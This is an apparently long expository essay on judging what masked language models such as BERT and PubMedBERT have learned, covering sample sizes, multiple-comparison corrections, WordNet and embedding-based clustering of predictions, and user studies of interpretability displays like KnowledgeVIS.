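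Spinner and colleagues also tested the model on which red berries grow on small green bushes. Raspberries were not among its top three predictions. When they added an instruction not to use the word "raspberries", it became the most probable answer. They concluded that the model had not understood the negation. A good follow-up would be to instruct the model to *use* the word "raspberries". If the word is equally probable under both instructions, "not" has no effect. If it is much more probable under the new instruction, "not" has some effect, but mentioning a word still makes it more likely.

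The models in these tests were small, with about 3 billion parameters or fewer, so their failures are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The method is more broadly useful, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. People who use a model through a chat window usually see only one answer at a time, so they have to send each probe repeatedly and count how often each answer appears.

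Testing an association takes more repetitions than most people would expect. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model recommends surgery more often for male patients than for female ones, and the true rates are 55% and 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with an ordinary test at the 5% level, the user needs about 390 answers for each sex. With 20 answers each, the margin of error on the difference is about 31 percentage points, so an observed gap of 10 points is almost no evidence of a real difference. These figures are for a single wording of the question. Most experts cannot read that many answers, so the tool has to help classify them.

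### How often people see patterns that are not there

Users comparing predictions in a grid have many chances to find coincidental differences. Five subjects in one template make ten pairs, so with 30 predictions for each subject, there are at least 300 chances to notice that a word is more probable for one subject than for another. Users look over the display until something stands out, rather than testing these differences one by one.

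Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. A test with a 5% error rate will detect a link in 5% of the cases where there isn't one. If a user makes n independent comparisons and none of the links is real, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 20 comparisons, this is 64%.

*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which over 60% of the insights that users reported were false. *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (Zgraggen, 2018) gives the full details. The participants were 28 university students who had taken introductory statistics and had some experience with data analysis. Each spent up to 15 minutes exploring a table of 300 or 1,000 rows about either online shoppers or people's sleep, and wrote down any observations they thought were reliable. The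 researchers had generated the tables, so they knew which variables were really related.

The students reported 155 insights. On average, 37.5% of a student's insights were correct. Students were wrong about 74% of the time when they claimed there was a pattern, but nearly always right when they claimed there wasn't one.

These figures depend on how rare the real patterns were. A table with 12 variables has 66 possible pairs, and the researchers made only 6 of them related. Someone who picked pairs at random would have been wrong 91% of the time. Related pairs are probably much more common among the words in a language model, so the share of false findings in interpretability work, including work with tools like KnowledgeVIS, could be much lower than 60%.

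Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, raise two other objections. The students had no reason to be cautious, because they lost nothing by reporting a false pattern. Their charts also didn't show how uncertain an average was. Sarma and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment with 180 people who had to decide which sales regions were profitable. They saw 12, 16 or 20 regions at a time, with data from only 20 of the 200 stores in each. They earned 50 points for correctly marking a region as profitable and lost 150 for wrongly doing so. They earned 10 points for correctly leaving a region unmarked and lost 40 for missing a profitable one. With these payoffs, it makes sense to mark a region only if it has at least about a two in three chance of being profitable.

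A third of the participants saw a dot for each store. Another third saw the average with an interval around it, and the rest saw a curve showing how probable different averages were. Among the regions that people marked as profitable, the average share of mistakes was 39% for those who saw intervals and 34% for those who saw curves. The share would have been 43% to 46% under a statistical rule that judged each region without allowing for the number of regions. People who saw only the dots did worse than this rule. None finished with a positive average score, compared with 23% of those who saw intervals and 32% of those who saw curves.

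Showing uncertainty helped, but not enough to keep the share of mistakes below 25%, as the payoffs were meant to do. People didn't become stricter when there were more regions on the screen, and only two of the 180 described a strategy that accounted for the number of regions in advance. Since everyone had the same payoffs, the experiment can't show whether the incentives made any difference.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

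One remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it also makes the tests miss many real effects. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure aims to keep the expected share of findings that are false below 5%.

Suppose a user has tested six possible associations and has a p-value for each. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there were no association. The user sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with 0.05 × i / 6:

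| Position | p-value | Threshold | Below the threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.0250 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.0333 | No |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0417 | No |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.0500 | No |

The user then finds the last row with a "yes" and accepts that association and all those above it, three in total. Without a correction, the user would have accepted five. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0083 for every test, so with that correction the user would have accepted only one. The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain benign ways.

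Correcting for multiple comparisons is easy arithmetic, but it requires knowing how many the user made. Zgraggen tested the students' insights on the same data they had explored, correcting only for the insights they had reported. About 11% of the confirmed findings were still false, roughly twice the intended rate. The students had also made many comparisons that they didn't report because they found nothing interesting. To count these, Zgraggen reviewed the recording of each session with the student, using eye-tracking data to see what they had looked at. Including these 620 unreported comparisons in the correction brought the share of false findings down to around 5%.

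No ordinary user will do this, so the software would have to keep count. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that does. Whenever a user filters a chart, the system assumes by default that the user is asking whether the filter makes a difference, and it runs a test. The user can change the question or delete it. The system uses alpha-investing because Benjamini-Hochberg needs all the p-values before it can accept any result, whereas users want an answer about the current chart. In alpha-investing, the user starts with an allowance for error, each test uses some of it, and each discovery restores some.

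A prompt grid could keep count in the same way, by treating each pair of subjects under a template as a question. But these default questions would often be wrong, because a user who enters "long" and "short" is interested in only some of the predictions, and a program can't easily tell which.

In *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, Pu and Kay (2018) argue that counting tests is too narrow an approach. Analysts also make choices after seeing the data, such as which subgroup to look at next, and these choices can produce false findings even if the analyst runs only one test at the end. A KnowledgeVIS user makes the same kind of choice when they keep rewording a template until the predictions look interesting. Pu and Kay also point out that many people want to estimate the size of an effect rather than decide whether it exists. For them, it is better to pull extreme estimates towards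 the average, especially those based on little data. If "long" has an effect of 5 points in one wording and about 1 point in nine others, 5 is probably a poor guess for an eleventh.

### Where the uncertainty lies

It isn't obvious where statistical uncertainty comes from in a masked language model. The students in Zgraggen's study saw a sample of shoppers, and another sample would have looked different. BERT always gives the same probabilities for the same sentence, so repeating a prompt would add no information.

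Sometimes the result for one sentence is all the user needs to know. Pu and Kay distinguish between looking something up in a dataset and drawing a general conclusion from it. A person who uses a chart to find a house to buy doesn't need a significance test. Similarly, a hospital whose software will always use one particular sentence only needs to know how the model completes that sentence.

An association has to hold in sentences the user hasn't tried. Results can vary with the wordings and subjects chosen, so a user who has tried two templates has, in a sense, a sample of two. For much the same reason, one participant in the KnowledgeVIS study suggested requiring a minimum number of prompts before trusting a pattern.

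An uncertainty display for a language model should therefore show how much an effect varies across wordings. Intervals and curves helped people in the experiment by Sarma and colleagues, and a tool could draw something similar for this variation. A row of ten dots, one for each wording, would be a good start. An interval around the probability for a single sentence would be meaningless, because that number is exact. When a model generates text, its answers vary with both the wording of the prompt and random sampling. Collecting a thousand answers to one prompt reduces only the uncertainty from sampling, because the user has still tested only one wording.

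### Testing on fresh wordings

In Zgraggen's study, checking the students' insights against a newly generated table also reduced the share of false findings to about 5%. This is simpler than reconstructing every comparison a person has made. People who study a language model can get new data by writing new sentences, which largely avoids the usual objection that new data are expensive or impossible to get. A medical researcher, by contrast, can't easily recruit another thousand patients.

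So it makes sense to let users explore as freely as they like and then make them test what they found:

1. Write down the hypothesis, including the subjects, the words to look for in the predictions and the direction of the effect.
2. Decide what result would count against it.
3. Write new wordings without running any of them. Ideally, someone else writes them, or they come from the documents that the model will have to deal with in practice.
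4. Run all of them and report all the results.
5. If there are several hypotheses, correct for their number.

For the association in PubMedBERT, a user might hypothesise that the lean is less favourable with "long" than with "short" in sentences about medical procedures. The user writes 20 new sentences, each about a different procedure, and counts how many show the effect. If there were no regular link, each sentence would be about as likely to go one way as the other. The probability of 15 or more sentences showing the effect would then be 2.1%, compared with 5.8% for 14 or more, so 15 is a reasonable threshold and 14 is too low.

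The count does not measure the size of the effect, so the user should also set a minimum effect size. A word can become ten times as probable and still have a probability of only 0.001, which is unlikely to matter in practice. Coscia and Endert acknowledge that the logarithmic colour scale in KnowledgeVIS, which makes patterns easier to see, can mislead in this way.

The 20 sentences also need to be reasonably different. If they all repeat "A long operation is _" with a different adverb, they provide little more evidence than one sentence would, and the calculation will make that evidence look far stronger than it is. Using 20 procedures helps, but the grammar should vary too, because it strongly affected SciBERT's output.

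This test would show only whether the link is consistent. The user needs another 20 sentences to find out whether PubMedBERT responds to the word "long" alone. These should be about things that patients want to last, such as remissions, pain relief or the battery of a pacemaker. If "long" is less favourable in at least 15 of them, Coscia and Endert's worry is justified. If it is more favourable in at least 15, the model's output depends on what is long. Any result in between is inconclusive.

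A user who then looks through the results for a pattern might notice that the model does well on remissions but badly on batteries. That is a good new hypothesis, but it came from these 20 sentences, so the user needs a different set to test it.

Tools could make this procedure easier to follow. KnowledgeVIS already has a grid for templates and a way to export the results. A designer could add a page for recording a hypothesis and hide a set of reserved templates until the user has recorded one.

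## Reducing the complexity of predictions

In KnowledgeVIS, ten prompts with 30 to 200 predicted words each produce 300 to 2,000 entries. Reading 2,000 entries at three seconds each would take an hour and forty minutes. Coscia and Endert used 289 prompts across their examples, which would produce 8,670 entries even with only 30 words per prompt.

A tool can shorten such a list in several ways, and each of them loses something:

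| Reduction | What the user still sees | What can disappear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the top k | The k most probable words for each prompt | Improbable words that matter |
| Filter | Words that all the prompts share, or words that only one of them has | Words that some of the prompts share |
| Group by meaning | A few named groups of words | Differences within a group |
| Merge output scores | One or two scores for each text | Which aspect of the text was good or bad |
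| Group inputs | One weight for several related inputs | Inputs with opposite effects |

### Cutting and filtering

Keeping only the k most probable words for each prompt works fairly well because a few words usually have high probabilities and most have low ones. But an improbable word can still be important. Suppose a paediatrician tests the sentence "You can give a feverish child _". Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness, in children with viral infections. If "aspirin" ranks 45th, with a probability of 0.002, a display of the top 30 words will omit it. Software that drew 100,000 answers from these probabilities would still recommend aspirin about 200 times.

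A tool could show the total probability of the displayed words, so that users know how much they are missing. The paediatrician also needs to be able to type in any word and see its probability, because the top 30 words could cover 95% of the probability and still leave out aspirin. The search box in KnowledgeVIS only highlights words that the tool has already retrieved.

KnowledgeVIS has two filters for the words that remain. "Shared only" keeps words that appear under every visible prompt, and "unique only" keeps words that appear under just one. With three or more prompts, both filters remove any word that appears under several prompts but not all of them. For example, Coscia and Endert found that BERT made similar favourable predictions, such as "good", for sentences about results and effects, but unfavourable ones, such as "powerless", for sentences about consequences. With all three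 prompts visible, either filter would remove a word that only "result" and "effect" share, although that overlap is the interesting pattern. Hiding the "consequence" prompt and applying "shared only" would bring the word back.

### How KnowledgeVIS groups words

Filtering still leaves a list of separate words. To collect them into semantic clusters, Coscia and Endert use WordNet, a database of English that places each meaning of a noun or verb under a broader one, as "red" comes under "color". The broader term is called a hypernym. The procedure has four steps:

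1. Measure the similarity of every pair of words. Wu-Palmer similarity is high if two words share a specific hypernym and low if they share only a general one. Let c be the most specific term above both x and y, and let depth be the number of levels from the top of the hierarchy, starting at 1. Then

   sim(x, y) = 2 × depth(c) / (depth(x) + depth(y))

   The distance between the words is 1 minus their similarity.

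2. Merge the words step by step. Each word starts as its own cluster, and the program keeps joining two clusters until only one is left. Ward linkage always chooses the merger that adds least to the total spread, where the spread of a cluster of n words is

   spread = (sum of the squared distances between all pairs) / n

3. Decide how many clusters to keep. The silhouette coefficient of a word is

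   s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the word's average distance from the other words in its cluster, and b is its average distance from the words in the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means the word fits its cluster well, and a negative value means it is closer to another cluster. A word alone in its cluster gets 0. The program chooses the number of clusters that gives the highest average value, unless the user sets a cut-off by hand.

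4. Label each cluster with the most specific hypernym that covers all its words.

Coscia and Endert also considered measuring similarity with word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, but found that Wu-Palmer led to better labels. This is not surprising, since the labels come from the same hierarchy that Wu-Palmer uses to measure similarity.

BERT's predictions for what people need in order to do things included "teacher", "pilot", "car", "plan" and "strategy". Here is a toy hierarchy for these five words, with depths in brackets. (The real WordNet has many more levels.)

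```
entity (1)
    physical entity (2)
        person (3)
            teacher (4)
            pilot (4)
        vehicle (3)
            car (4)
    abstraction (2)
        idea (3)
            plan (4)
            strategy (4)
```

The most specific term above both "teacher" and "pilot" is "person", so their similarity is 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75 and their distance is 0.25. "Plan" and "strategy" are also 0.25 apart. "Car" is 0.5 from both "teacher" and "pilot". All the other distances are 0.75.

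Ward linkage first joins "teacher" with "pilot" and "plan" with "strategy", each of which adds 0.03 to the spread. Next, "car" could join the people, adding 0.16, or the ideas, adding 0.36, so it joins the people. Putting everything into one cluster would add another 0.58. The silhouettes for two and three clusters are:

| Clusters | teacher and pilot | car | plan and strategy | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
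| Two | 0.50 each | 0.33 | 0.67 each | 0.53 |
| Three | 0.50 each | 0 | 0.67 each | 0.47 |

Four clusters would score even lower, so the program keeps two. It labels one "idea" and the other, which contains a teacher, a pilot and a car, "physical entity". Most people would probably prefer three clusters, because the teacher and the pilot would then share the label "person". Three clusters score lower than two because "car" scores 0 when it is alone, but a user could still get three by setting the cut-off lower.

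### How the groups can mislead

Labels can become too broad because each one has to cover every word in its cluster. In the toy example, a single odd word can turn "person" into "physical entity". Coscia and Endert's examples include "physical entity" for both "teacher" and "field", and "abstraction" for "better". A designer can easily check whether a label would fit the words in other clusters just as well. The designer could also use the most specific term that covers, say, four fifths of the words, and list the exceptions beside it.

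Broad labels are also weak evidence. Coscia and Endert noticed that prompts about snakes and cats mostly led to "physical entity" predictions, while prompts about strategies and ideas mostly led to "abstraction". They saw this as a sign that BERT had learned what the words mean. It may have, but these two labels cover almost every noun in English, so predicting a word with the right label is a very easy test.

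Other words are missing from WordNet. Princeton last updated it long before 2020, so it has no entry for COVID-19, and a specialist will quickly find other gaps. It also leaves out pronouns, and BERT's vocabulary includes word fragments that no dictionary lists. WordNet has no hierarchy of broader terms for adjectives. KnowledgeVIS put "pregnant" in a cluster called "condition", presumably through the noun "pregnancy", but many adjectives have no suitable noun. If a tool drops these words or puts them in a miscellaneous cluster, the user may not realise how many there are. Listing them separately, with their total probability, would be better.

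Even when a word is in WordNet, the tool may use the wrong meaning. For example, PubMedBERT predicted "safe" in sentences about short treatments, but the word can also mean a strongbox. WordNet has no entry for "she", but it lists "he" as the symbol for helium. A user studying whether a model links jobs to men or women could therefore find "she" missing and "he" grouped with gases. That mistake is obvious, but a subtler one could easily go unnoticed, so the tool should show the definition it used when the user points at a word.

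Words with several meanings also distort the distances between words. If a program measures the distance between two words by their closest pair of meanings, "bank" is close to both "river" and "loan", which are far from each other, so no map could show all three distances correctly.

Ward linkage needs such a map because it treats words as points in ordinary (Euclidean) space, possibly with many dimensions. The five words in the toy example fit into such a space, since they all have the same depth. The words no longer all fit if the model also predicts "nurse", at the same level as "teacher", and "person" itself. "Teacher", "pilot" and "nurse" are all 0.25 apart, so they form an equilateral triangle. The point nearest to all three corners is the centre, which is 0.144 from each. But "person" is only 1 − 6/7, or 0.143, from each word, and no point is that close to all three corners.

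The discrepancy is tiny here, though it becomes proportionally larger further down the hierarchy. The program still computes a spread and produces neat clusters, so nothing will look wrong. A user can check by repeating the analysis with average linkage, which joins the clusters with the smallest average distance between their words and does not need a Euclidean space. If a word changes cluster, any conclusion that depends on which cluster it belongs to is doubtful.

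### Embeddings and labels written by models

Many newer tools use embeddings instead of WordNet. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a word or a longer text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. A model trained on medical articles can produce a useful embedding for a drug that WordNet lacks. If the tool embeds the whole completed sentence, "safe" in a sentence about surgery will probably not end up near strongboxes. Embeddings are also points in a Euclidean space, so Ward linkage is appropriate if the tool uses Euclidean distances between them.

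Opposites often get similar embeddings because people use them in similar sentences. "Safe" and "dangerous" might well share a cluster, which would hide the difference between long and short treatments that Coscia and Endert found in PubMedBERT. Embeddings also don't come with labels, so a language model now usually writes them.

A model given only the words in a cluster can easily choose a name that is too broad. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) therefore also includes examples from nearby clusters in the prompt, and the name must clearly exclude them. "Physical entity" would be too broad if the nearby examples included a table.

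Labels can also be tested. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), a model wrote titles and descriptions for 64 clusters of texts, and a model then assigned new texts to clusters using only those labels. It was right 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance, so the labels were clearly informative. The errors occurred either because the labels were unclear or because the clusters overlapped. A designer could give the same test to a few doctors or teachers in an afternoon.

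Good names can make poor clusters look convincing. *Agentic AutoSurvey* (2025) includes a report that sorts 100 papers about AI agents into nine clusters, with sensible names like "Planning and Task Decomposition". The clusters had a silhouette score of 0.055, so on average the papers were barely closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. One cluster contained a single paper. A reader who saw only the names would have no reason to suspect these problems, so tools should also show how well separated the clusters are.

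Longer descriptions can also be vague or hard to read. *LangLasso* (2026) found that some of the descriptions a model wrote for clusters were vague and tended to miss important features. For instance, the model wrote that a value was "higher" without giving the difference. Descriptions that reported averages and standard deviations were more precise but harder for non-experts to read.

Finally, a model may not group things as people would. *Card Sorting Simulator* (2025) compares a model's groupings with those people made by sorting cards into categories, a common way to plan website menus. It reports that the two could be very similar, but that the model also produced "phantom groupings". For example, the model put commercial materials together under "Sales & marketing", while people sorted them by subject. Neither grouping is wrong, but a tool for domain experts should probably start from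 the categories they already use.

### Grouping long answers

Whole answers are harder to group than words because two answers can be alike in one respect and different in another, as with the stories about Joe and Fido. So someone has to decide which respect matters. In *Calibrated?* (2026), GPT-5-mini grouped answers to medical questions by clinical meaning. It was told to put two answers together if they expressed the same core idea, such as the same diagnosis, treatment or class of drug, even if the wording or level of detail differed.

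The clustering rule is sensible, but a clinician might want to change it. Ibuprofen and aspirin belong to the same class of anti-inflammatory drugs, so two answers that recommend them for a feverish child could end up in one cluster. The researchers inspected 50 clusters and confirmed that the answers in each were similar. They left a larger evaluation by human experts to later work, partly because their measure of how much answers vary only needs a reasonable grouping. Checking that the answers within a cluster are similar also doesn't show whether the model has split one clinical idea between two clusters.

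A long answer may also contain several ideas and so belong in several groups. One solution is to divide the texts before grouping them. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) does this with contributions to public consultations, splitting them into separate arguments and rewriting each one more clearly before clustering. To test whether the rewriting helped, the researchers showed a model the same original arguments in two arrangements, one based on the rewritten versions and one not. The model chose the arrangement based on the rewritten versions 90% of the time. Clearer wording can't explain this result, because the texts shown were identical in both arrangements.

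That is a careful comparison, but the judge was a language model. *CALLIOPE* (2026), which groups records of how people use AI, also uses a model to choose the better of two clusterings. The model's instructions cover topics, the accuracy of names and how well the clusters separate. A clustering can do well on all of these and still be useless to a doctor looking for dangerous advice, if it groups dangerous and harmless answers on the same topic together.

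Splitting texts also skews counts, because models that write more contribute more pieces. In one task in *EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests of economic decision-making, the wordiest model wrote 6.7 times as many paragraphs of notes as the briefest, so it would have dominated many clusters just by writing more. The researchers therefore divided each model's count in a cluster by its total number of paragraphs. They also repeated the analysis with equal numbers of paragraphs from each model and got similar results.

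Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evalet*, describe a tool that groups pieces of text by what they do rather than by their topic. The user uploads a set of model outputs and describes a criterion, such as whether an explanation suits a young child. A language model then does the following for each output:

1. It picks out the fragments that are relevant to the criterion.
2. It writes a short description of each fragment's function.
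3. It rates that function as good or bad for the criterion.

One explanation of the immune system had T cells "shooting their special microscopic guns", and another part of the example compared them to armoured tanks. The two phrases share hardly any words, but both use images of war, so the tool puts them in the same cluster. If the cluster is large, the user learns that the model relies too much on such images, which a list of scores would not show.

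To form the clusters, the tool embeds the descriptions, groups similar ones and has a model name the groups. It then combines these into broader groups, and the model merges duplicates and corrects misplaced ones. The first round leaves out descriptions that are unlike all the others. This keeps the clusters tidy, but users who move from cluster to cluster could miss the only dangerous sentence in a hundred answers if it is among those left out.

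Kim and colleagues tested fragment extraction on passages in which people had marked errors. The tool found 90% of the marked sentences, compared with 84% for a method that scored the whole text and then picked out fragments. About 40% of the sentences it selected were unmarked. It also chose the better of two answers more often than the whole-text method (80% against 76%). Its mistakes included flagging several sentences as harmful in an answer about how to pop a balloon.

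In a user study, ten people examined outputs with the full tool, which shows a separate rating for each fragment of an output, and with a version that gave only an overall score and justification for each output. With the full tool, they found 48% more cases in which the model's evaluation was inconsistent or disagreed with their own. They also felt more confident about acting on the problems they found. Part of the increase could be due to the separate ratings giving them more to disagree with. The study also had no independent answer key for judging who was right when participants and the model disagreed.

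All ten participants had worked on projects with language models, and Kim and colleagues did not recruit them for their expertise in the subject of the texts. The study is therefore encouraging for developers but provides little evidence about doctors or teachers. *LangLasso* did not include a user study.

Some researchers involve domain experts in making the groups. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), models extracted key phrases from doctors' questions, grouped them and proposed themes. Human experts then edited the themes, and a model applied the edited themes to every question. This saves experts time because they read a list of themes instead of every question. But the method groups questions rather than answers, and the editing didn't test whether the themes improve anyone's judgement.

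Examples from the field can also help a model group terms at the right level of detail. *Generating Natural-Language Surgical Feedback* (2025) groups the terms that surgical trainers use for instruments, actions and tissues. A model first grouped the terms without examples, then used a few examples to merge overly fine clusters into broader ones that reflected their function. A surgeon should choose those examples, because an outsider may not know which differences between instruments matter.

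### Merging scores and inputs

Sometimes the display is complicated because each text has many scores. The experts who marked summaries for iScore used six criteria, each on a scale from 1 to 4. The team combined these marks into two scores, content and wording, using principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the marks that preserve as much of the variation between summaries as possible.

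Two scores are much easier to plot and compare than six. But a summary that has the main idea and no details can get the same content score as a rambling one with plenty of details, even though the two students need different advice. Principal component analysis also preserves the differences that are largest among the marked summaries, which may not be the ones that matter most to a teacher. A tool could address this by letting users open a score to see the marks behind it, but only for summaries that experts have marked. For new summaries, the models predict only the merged scores.

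Merging may make the scores easier to predict. Coscia and colleagues cite earlier work in which models explained 66% to 79% of the variation in merged scores, whereas another team's models had explained 55% of the variation in its own data. The difference could have other causes, and a more predictable score is not necessarily more useful to a student.

Designers can also group a model's inputs. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, do this using the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence e favours one hypothesis h over another, h′:

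weight of evidence = log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

Suppose that a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it. The weight of a fever is then log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. To get the new odds of flu, a doctor also needs the odds before the fever was known:

log (new odds) = log (old odds) + weight of evidence

If new evidence doubles the odds that a patient has a disease, odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% chance) become 2 to 9 (an 18% chance). Many people would expect a higher figure because they forget how rare the disease was to begin with, so it helps to show the starting odds and the effect of the evidence separately.

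Weights add up, so a tool can replace hundreds of symptoms with a few groups and show one weight for each. Each group's weight depends on the groups before it, so changing the order can change the individual weights but not their total. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also narrow down the possible answers in stages. The tool might first show why a viral disease is more likely than a bacterial one, then why flu is more likely than the other viral diseases. If each stage rules out about half of the remaining diseases, narrowing a thousand diseases to one takes about ten stages.

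Adding up the weights in a group can hide a conflict. If one symptom has a weight of 3 and another in the same group has −3, the group has a total weight of 0 and looks irrelevant. A doctor would surely want to know that two strong symptoms contradict each other.

In a user study, ten machine learning practitioners used an interpretability tool to explain how a model sorted news articles into six categories, based on 59 inputs such as an article's length and number of links. They could see weights for single inputs or for groups of inputs. All ten switched between the two, with no strong overall preference. People with more machine learning experience tended to rely on single inputs, while those who dealt with customers gave answers based on groups more often.

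Seven of the ten participants struggled with the idea of prior probabilities (the "old odds") in the 40-minute tutorial. Seven answered accurately when the questions required explanations in stages. Some confused a negative weight with a negative input value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. Some of the more experienced participants distrusted the groups because they thought a program had made them, although the researchers had made them by hand. So a tool should probably tell users who made its groups. The study had no control condition and no domain experts, but it is a good argument for groups that users can open.

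### Easier to read, but not better judged

Reducing complexity should at least save time. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity slow people down. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed the results of the 367 who passed the practice questions. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited various fictional aliens. They had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

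The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts and how often the same terms came up. A new concept might be a made-up name for "calm or nodding, and sunny", which later rules used. Participants had to work out what the system would recommend, check a recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference.

New concepts slowed people down most. Going from one new concept to five added about 20 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while longer rules added about 10 seconds. Repeated terms made little difference. Surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time instead of giving it a name. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but people made more mistakes on questions about changed facts than on questions about what the system would recommend.

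This matters for semantic clusters because the user has to understand every label. Replacing 200 words with 15 unfamiliar names may save less time than it seems to. But a doctor already knows what "antibiotics" means, and the alien experiments excluded this kind of knowledge. Labels from the expert's own field should therefore take much less time to understand than "abstraction", though these experiments can't show how much less.

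Complexity can also cause errors. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), a study with 1,000 people, found that participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to work out a model's prediction rose. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions, so the extra difficulty in their study may have slowed participants rather than caused errors.

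Both studies tested whether people could follow a system. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) also tested whether people could notice when a model was wrong. It reports four preregistered experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either how much each feature added to the price or only the prediction. All versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

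In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. This mattered because participants who had a model would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied its predictions.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price for the apartment was much too high. People who could see this figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and typical American prices gave the same result.

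The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In a third experiment, 999 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw a model, and the disadvantage of seeing its workings disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants corrected the price more, and seeing the workings no longer made a significant difference among them. It was again a disadvantage for participants who saw no warning.

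Simplifying the model did not solve this problem. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature version, which was the easiest to predict, and people still missed the mistake. Drawing attention to the unusual case did help. A tool that groups predictions should therefore highlight the words that fit their cluster badly, and it could ask users what they expect before showing them the groups. Experts who are good at spotting odd cases may need this help less than the participants, who were members of the public, not estate agents.

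## Supporting judgements of overall performance

Someone who uses one of these tools for an afternoon may see a thousand predictions and remember perhaps a dozen. They then have to decide whether the model is good enough, for which cases, and whether another model would be better. The predictions they remember are a poor basis for these decisions because people remember what is odd. A list of 20 marking errors also looks much the same whether they came from 400 summaries or 100, although the model's accuracy is 95% in the first case and 80% in the second.

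### Three views of the same predictions

KnowledgeVIS displays predictions in three ways, side by side. One is a heat map, which lets users look up exact values and find gaps. It has a row for each word and a column for each prompt, and a darker cell means a higher probability. A crosshatched cell means the word was not retrieved for that prompt. A user who wonders whether PubMedBERT ever predicts "dangerous" for short treatments can find the row and read along it. The map gets long, though, when the prompts share few predicted words.

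The set view shows which words the prompts share and how they rank. Each prompt has its own column of words, with more probable words in larger type, and lines join words that appear in several columns. When the user clicks on a word, its occurrences line up and the columns without it fade. If the columns are in rank order, the tool also spells out only the word's neighbours and draws bars for the rest of each list, so the user can quickly see that a word is near the top of one list and near the bottom of another. But ranks don't show how much more probable one word is than the next, and the first word may be barely ahead of the second or fifteen times as probable. Long words also take up more space than short ones in the same size of type.

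The scatter plot is for finding patterns across all the prompts. Each prompt is a point that the user can drag, and each word lies closer to the prompts that make it more probable. For example, Coscia and Endert found "park" and "garden" between BERT's prompts about snakes and cats. The usual formula for this kind of layout is a weighted average, where p₁ is the word's probability under prompt 1, and so on:

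position = (p₁ × position of prompt 1 + p₂ × position of prompt 2 + …) / (p₁ + p₂ + …)

Because the formula divides by the total, a word's position depends only on the ratio of its probabilities. A word with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 under two prompts appears in the same place as one with 0.0002 and 0.0001. KnowledgeVIS draws the first word larger, but Coscia and Endert warn that users are more likely to notice position than size.

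Words can also end up together by accident. Suppose four prompts sit at the corners of a square. A word that is equally probable under the top left and bottom right prompts will land in the centre. So will a word equally probable under the other two, although no prompt produces both words. Dragging one corner will separate them, so users should always try this before trusting a cluster. One participant in the KnowledgeVIS study both praised and criticised the plot for making interesting but possibly spurious correlations stand out.

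The choice of scale matters in every view. On the heat map's default logarithmic scale, the step from 0.0001 to 0.001 changes the colour as much as the step from 0.01 to 0.1, although the second is a hundred times as large. The logarithmic scale is therefore good for finding associations, and the linear scale is good for judging how often they would affect an output. The darkest colour stands for the highest probability on display, so adding one prompt with a very strong prediction makes everything else paler. The colours in two screenshots are comparable only if both have the same range.

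### BERT and DistilBERT

Coscia and Endert used these views to compare BERT with DistilBERT on four kinds of sentence: where something is, what effect something has, why a person is in some state, and what a person needs to do something. They concluded that BERT understood complex reasoning well. DistilBERT did about as well on places and needs but badly on effects and reasons, where most of its predictions remained after they filtered for words that all the prompts shared. They suggested that DistilBERT, and perhaps small models in general, can represent relationships between nouns but handle verbs poorly.

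The shared predictions are good evidence of a weakness, though the rest of the verdict is much less secure. If swapping "healthy" for "sick" hardly changes what a model predicts, the model is making little use of the most important word in the sentence.

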